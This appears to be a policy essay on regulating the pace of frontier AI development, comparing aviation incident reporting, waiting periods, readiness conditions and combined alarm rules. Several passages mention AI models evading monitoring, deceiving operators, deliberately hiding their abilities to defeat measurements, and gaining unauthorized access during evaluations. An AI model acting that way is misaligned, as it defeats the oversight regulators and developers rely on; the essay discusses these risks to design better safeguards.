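### The comparison with aviation

Aviation is the usual model for learning from incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that an aviation accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident only makes an accident much more likely. A cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns them. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and the paper attributes much of aviation's safety to the shared study of accidents and incidents.

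Aviation regulators usually track accidents per departure, because most of the danger is in taking off and landing. A rate per mile would make an airline with long flights look safer than one with short flights, even if both were equally likely to crash on any trip. AI has no agreed equivalent of a departure, though for agents, starting a task with access to outside systems might come close.

A crash in December 1974 showed the value of sharing information about near misses. A TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which anyone in American aviation can report such events.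 NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation that did not cause an accident.

AI regulators could copy aviation's shared database, independent investigations and protection for people who report incidents, but its statistics would be harder to copy. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months, before many incidents can accumulate. A crash is also hard to hide and usually kills at most a few hundred people, whereas an AI agent can repeat its mistakes across many systems.

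American aviation statistics leave sabotage and terrorism out of the accident rate. Doing the same for AI would remove about half the data, because the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 51 percent of the AI Incident Database's records as intentional. Including intentional incidents, however, would make a company's rate depend partly on how many criminals chose its product.

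The most important lesson from aviation may be a reason not to use near misses in a pacing rule. People report near misses partly because doing so protects them from punishment. If each report counted toward a legal limit, that protection would disappear.

### Whether to limit harm itself

Of all the units, harmful incidents best match what legislatures and courts respond to. Courts need an injury, and legislatures often act after a dramatic event. Like a limit on job losses, a limit on incidents needs no conversion from index points or doublings. It would also give companies a reason to make their models safer, because a company that prevented incidents could advance as fast as it liked. A cap on compute or capability applies equally to safe and dangerous models.

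That last advantage assumes that current incidents indicate future danger, but most recorded incidents concern other problems. Of the 148 recent additions to the AI Incident Database, 27 involve scams and impersonation, and only 11 involve agents or cybersecurity. In MIT's tracker, only 2 percent of incidents happened before deployment. But the three incidents of unauthorized access that Anthropic disclosed in July and describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) happened during evaluations, as AISI's did. A model doing research inside a company could become much more dangerous without affecting the total number of incidents.

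The same mix makes the unit hard for companies to control. Scammers can keep using models that are already available, so incidents might not fall for years after a company stopped training new ones. If a rule adopted at the end of 2022 had let the yearly count rise from 100 to 200 over three years, the count in the AI Incident Database would have passed that limit in 2024, when it reached 233. The leading companies would have had to slow down partly because of wrongful arrests, robotaxi accidents and fake videos made with other companies' software.

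The limit would also take effect only after people had suffered the harm, even if a legislature had written the trigger into law in advance.

Legislatures can discourage companies from hiding incidents by fining those that do, protecting employees who report them and accepting reports from victims. These measures work best for serious harm, because a death or a large theft leaves someone outside the company with a reason to complain. A near miss inside a company may have no outside witness. A legislature could follow aviation and punish companies for hiding near misses, without counting the ones they report toward the limit. It would then get more early warnings, but they wouldn't automatically trigger a slowdown.

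## Waiting periods, readiness conditions and rules with several measures

Every unit discussed so far does badly on at least one of the six tests. A legislature could instead require waiting periods, let companies advance only when safeguards or institutions are ready, or combine several measures so that one makes up for another's weakness.

### Waiting periods

Legislatures and courts already work to deadlines, and anyone can count days. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced two delays. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's main reason, quoted in Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, was to gain time to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). Anthropic will also wait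 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The six-week delay may achieve less than the two-week one. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the postponement pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed a training run but not the research behind it, so the run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers find in the meantime. They mainly lose six weeks of help from the finished model. If that model speeds up research by a fraction s, getting it 42 days late sets research back by roughly 42 × s / (1 + s) days. A setback of two to three days therefore implies a speedup of about 5 to 8 percent.

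The 14-day wait matters more because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic keeps the wait in place while AI increasingly speeds up its own development, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the expected delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The second delay is longer than the wait because each late model also delays its successors. All these estimates are medians of wide distributions.

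The forecast for 60 to 90 days also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could introduce ten small upgrades, none significant by itself, and never have to wait. To prevent this, the law would have to define "significantly" by some measure of capability, so a waiting period still needs one of the other units.

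#### When progress speeds up

A fixed wait also permits more progress as progress accelerates. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's models had been improving by about 15.5 points a year. The new rate is 28.8 points a year if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, or 67.4 if it changed with Opus 4.6. The table shows how far a company's best model would advance at each rate during a wait.

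| Length of wait | At 15.5 points a year | At 28.8 points a year | At 67.4 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.6 points | 1.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 90 days | 3.8 points | 7.1 points | 16.6 points |
| 6 months | 7.8 points | 14.4 points | 33.7 points |

The highest rate depends heavily on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's public index rose much more slowly. But even at the middle rate, if outside evaluators spent 90 days studying a new model, the company's best model would be about seven points ahead of it by the time they finished.

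A waiting period limits how often AI can help build its successor, but not how much each successor improves. In a simple model:

pace = gain per generation / (building time + wait)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a model takes three months, the wait lasts another three, and each generation gains 5 points. Capability then rises by 10 points a year. If AI researchers get better and the gain per generation doubles, capability rises by 20 points a year under the same wait, or by 60 points instead of 30 over the life of a three-year law. A regulator would have to lengthen the wait to nine months to restore the old pace. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially, but the agency would have to measure the gains to know by how much.

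Westover suggests stricter rules as a stopgap, such as a six-month wait or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. The ban wouldn't loosen when progress accelerated, because the permitted models would stay the same. It would become stricter every year as the gap between those models and the newest ones grew. A wait as long as the three-year law would be close to a ban from the start, since in December 2026 it would leave researchers with models from GPT-4's first year.

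### Readiness conditions

The EU set a date for its high-risk AI rules, then moved it because the technical standards weren't ready. A readiness condition replaces the date with whatever was supposed to be in place by then. A pacing rule with such a condition would make companies wait until it was met.

#### Safeguards

In OpenAI's essay of November 30, Altman and Brockman propose a readiness condition that would limit superintelligence relative to people and require safeguards before each step up. Altman added on X that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow. Both believe AI should give people as much power as possible and leave them in control of the future, which they see as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They write that commercial competition gives people choices and helps prevent concentrations of power, and that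 countries have a growing interest in the most capable systems, but that people must also keep their individual freedom.

A limit that rises with every improvement in safeguards has no fixed ceiling, and Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, commented that OpenAI had found a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Such a limit could still hold companies back for years if someone independent decided when the safeguards were sufficient. The phrase "relative to people" is a more serious problem. Pachocki's loss figures, the suggested yardstick, compare models with earlier models, not with people. If the comparison is with people who use AI tools, each better model could raise the limit for the next.

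Under safety-case-based pacing, a company must convince independent auditors that its model is safe. Westover objects that this requirement takes effect too late and doesn't prevent theft, and both objections would hold even if the auditors never made a mistake.

Westover also argues that foreign governments have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now shows that a company is serious because it requires a sacrifice. Westover adds that a company that fears a halt may avoid releasing its models or running tests in which they might misbehave, leaving everyone else knowing less about what the models can do.

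Real auditors would make mistakes. Westover mainly expects them to be too lenient, but also lists the opposite risk, that they halt development for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. The outcome would depend heavily on the default when auditors are unsure. A rule that lets the company proceed will often be too weak, while one that requires it to stop may halt development for years.

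The best argument for readiness conditions is that a speed limit doesn't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. A company that waits six months may then use a model that deceives its operators, so somebody still has to judge the model itself. Lifland, who shares most of Westover's criticisms, accepts that governments should be able to block training, internal use and release, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. A readiness condition that covers training and security also answers much of the objection about theft. Westover agrees that risk assessment should inform the pace, but objects to letting it alone decide the pace. This is a good argument for using both speed limits and readiness conditions, although the auditors' task would be just as hard.

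#### Legislatures and courts

Leicht describes pacing as speeding up when security and resilience allow it and slowing down when progress would overwhelm institutions. A law could try to state when an institution is ready. For a legislature, the condition might be that a law on liability for AI agents has taken effect, or that the responsible agency has published its standards and hired its inspectors. For courts, the condition might be that a judge has ruled on the main legal question. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the ruling on fair use came ten months after the authors sued.

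Under a readiness condition, a divided legislature could stop AI progress indefinitely by doing nothing, which would give opponents of AI a reason to keep it divided. A court can't make itself ready, because it has to wait for someone who has been harmed to sue. If companies had to wait for a ruling on a new kind of harm, somebody would have to suffer that harm before the companies could proceed.

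A drill might work better than a list of completed laws because it would test an agency's ability to respond. Evaluators could simulate an incident and measure how long the agency takes to obtain the company's records, identify the model and order its withdrawal. The agency could repeat the drill with each new generation of models, since an institution that is ready for the AI of month 0 may not be ready for the AI of month 36.

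The law could also set a minimum and a maximum wait. If companies had to wait for a successful drill before each new step, but always at least three months and never more than 12, they could take between three and 12 steps during a three-year law. The minimum would discourage hasty approval. The maximum would keep a slow agency from halting progress indefinitely, but it would also let companies proceed even if the agency wasn't ready.

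### Several measures at once

Because pretraining loss misses so much, Kaplan wants companies to track three other things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and a model's general ability is only part of that danger.

The speedup of AI research is the closest of the three to a direct measure of pace, but it is hard to define. AP (2026) summarized METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. If a law limited each company to twice its previous year's pace, a company could double its pace every year and be eight times as fast after three years. The law would have to compare each year's pace with a fixed baseline to prevent this.

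Researchers also disagree about how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that the pace of progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It puts the figure at about eight times in the AI Futures Project's model, while Anthropic's estimate implies roughly 40 times. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of working speed, working four times as fast would speed up progress by about 80 percent on Redwood's guess, 60 percent on the AI Futures Project's model and 30 percent on Anthropic's estimate. A regulator that measured working speed exactly would therefore still not know how much faster AI was advancing.

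Outsiders may not be able to check the measurement either. According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. A company that has found a better way to do research can't easily prove how well the method works without giving rivals a hint about it.

#### Anthropic's published figures

Five days after Amodei's September essay, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, proposed three measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents and intervene in their actions, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company.

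*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the best-known result. AI "leads" when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, and "collaborates" when people make them, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). In the week of July 13 to 20, AI-driven research used about 12 percent of research compute and safety work used 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

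The share of research done by AI is therefore 26 percent if measured by work, or 12 percent if measured by compute. A cap of 20 percent would forbid Anthropic's practice only if it counted work. A legal limit based on a single week would also be easy to meet, because a company could schedule its AI-driven experiments for other weeks. The figures are more useful as public information. If the 26 percent became 50 percent in a year, measured in the same way, a legislature would learn how fast AI's role in research was growing, which no test of a finished model could show.

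#### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's outline for federal legislation combines information about AI companies with powers to hold them back.

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk |
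| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly the access of employees, who check that safety practices work as described |
| Speed limit | The waiting period of 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Limits on the pace of progress itself; Amodei favors blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security |

These measures would support each other. For instance, embedded evaluators could check whether a company waits and whether an unreleased model has passed a threshold. Lifland supports the first three principles but wants longer waits, and would rather cap research compute than set capability thresholds.

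Amodei also proposes that federal law should mostly set a minimum, so that states can go further, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the proposal in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. They matter for institutional lag because states can act faster than the federal government. California passed SB 53 and brought it into force in 12 months. If a federal law took three years and blocked state laws when it arrived, it would stop the legislatures most able to correct its mistakes from doing so.

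#### How many measures must agree

A rule with several measures needs a provision for when they disagree. Suppose a regulator checks three measures every quarter. Each raises an alarm 10 percent of the time when nothing is wrong and 80 percent of the time when there is a real danger, and their errors are independent.

Suppose each of three independent measures has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real danger. If any one measure can trigger a response, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, and the chance of detecting a real danger is 1 − 0.2³, or 99 percent. If all three must trigger, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.1³, or 0.1 percent, but the chance of detection falls to 0.8³, or 51 percent. Requiring two of the three gives fewer false alarms and better detection than using one measure alone.

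| Rule | False alarm in one check | Detection of a real danger | At least one false alarm in a three-year law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 10% | 80% | 72% |
| Any of three | 27% | 99% | 98% |
| At least two of three | 3% | 90% | 29% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51% | 1% |

The right rule depends on what the alarm does. If it only sends evaluators to take a closer look, a false alarm does little harm, and any one measure should be enough to trigger it. If it halts a company's research, an "any of three" rule would probably destroy support for the law, because it would produce about three false alarms in three years.

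The risk that companies will manipulate the measures is a reason to prefer stricter rules. If any one of the three measures can trigger a response, a company has to keep all three low to avoid it, but if all three must trigger, the company can keep just one low and will choose the easiest to manipulate.

In practice the errors won't be independent. Kaplan's three measures could all fail together if a model deliberately hid its abilities, or if the company supplied misleading data for all of them. If this happened in one in ten cases of real danger, detection under the two-of-three rule would fall from 90 to 81 percent. A fourth measure from the same company would help little. A measure from outside, such as thefts that victims report to the police, would help more because a company can't falsify it in the same way.

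### A limit with a separate review

The measures don't all have to trigger the same response. A legislature could put a capability limit in the law and use economic and incident data only to revise it. Companies can test a model's capabilities before using it, but they can't measure the resulting job losses or crimes until afterward. The economic and incident data would show whether the limit was set at a level institutions could cope with.

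The law might define the limit relative to a reference model, so that changes in an index don't alter the limit. It might also require embedded evaluators to test internal models as well as released ones. An agency would then recalculate the permitted rate every year as c / g′, where c is how much change institutions can absorb and g′ is how much change each index point brings.

Suppose institutions can absorb changes to 2 percent of jobs a year. Each index point changes 0.2 percent of jobs in the first year, and that share doubles every year, to 0.4 percent and then 0.8 percent. Suppose also that the agency gets its data a year late. The table compares three rules that all start at 10 index points a year.

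| Year | Limit never revised | Limit revised with data a year late | Limit revised with current data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 index points, 2% of jobs | 10 index points, 2% of jobs | 10 index points, 2% of jobs |
| 2 | 10 index points, 4% of jobs | 10 index points, 4% of jobs | 5 index points, 2% of jobs |
| 3 | 10 index points, 8% of jobs | 5 index points, 4% of jobs | 2.5 index points, 2% of jobs |
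| Total jobs changed | 14% | 10% | 6% |

Even with late data, the review removes half of the excess over the 6 percent that institutions can absorb. The agency could do better by assuming that the trend in g′ will continue, but it would then be slowing companies down based on a forecast.

Data on serious incidents can arrive much faster than job statistics. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could justify a special review within weeks. Near misses could inform the review too, as long as the limit didn't tighten automatically after a fixed number of them.

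The original law has to give the agency this power. If the legislature had to pass each revision, and each took 36 months, the limit would not change during the period in the table. But the agency could also use this power to loosen the limit, and AI companies would lobby it to do so after every good jobs report. The law could let the agency tighten the limit at once but loosen it only after a public hearing and two consecutive reviews with good results. Companies would lose some time whenever the agency had been too cautious, but one year of good results would not be enough to loosen the limit.
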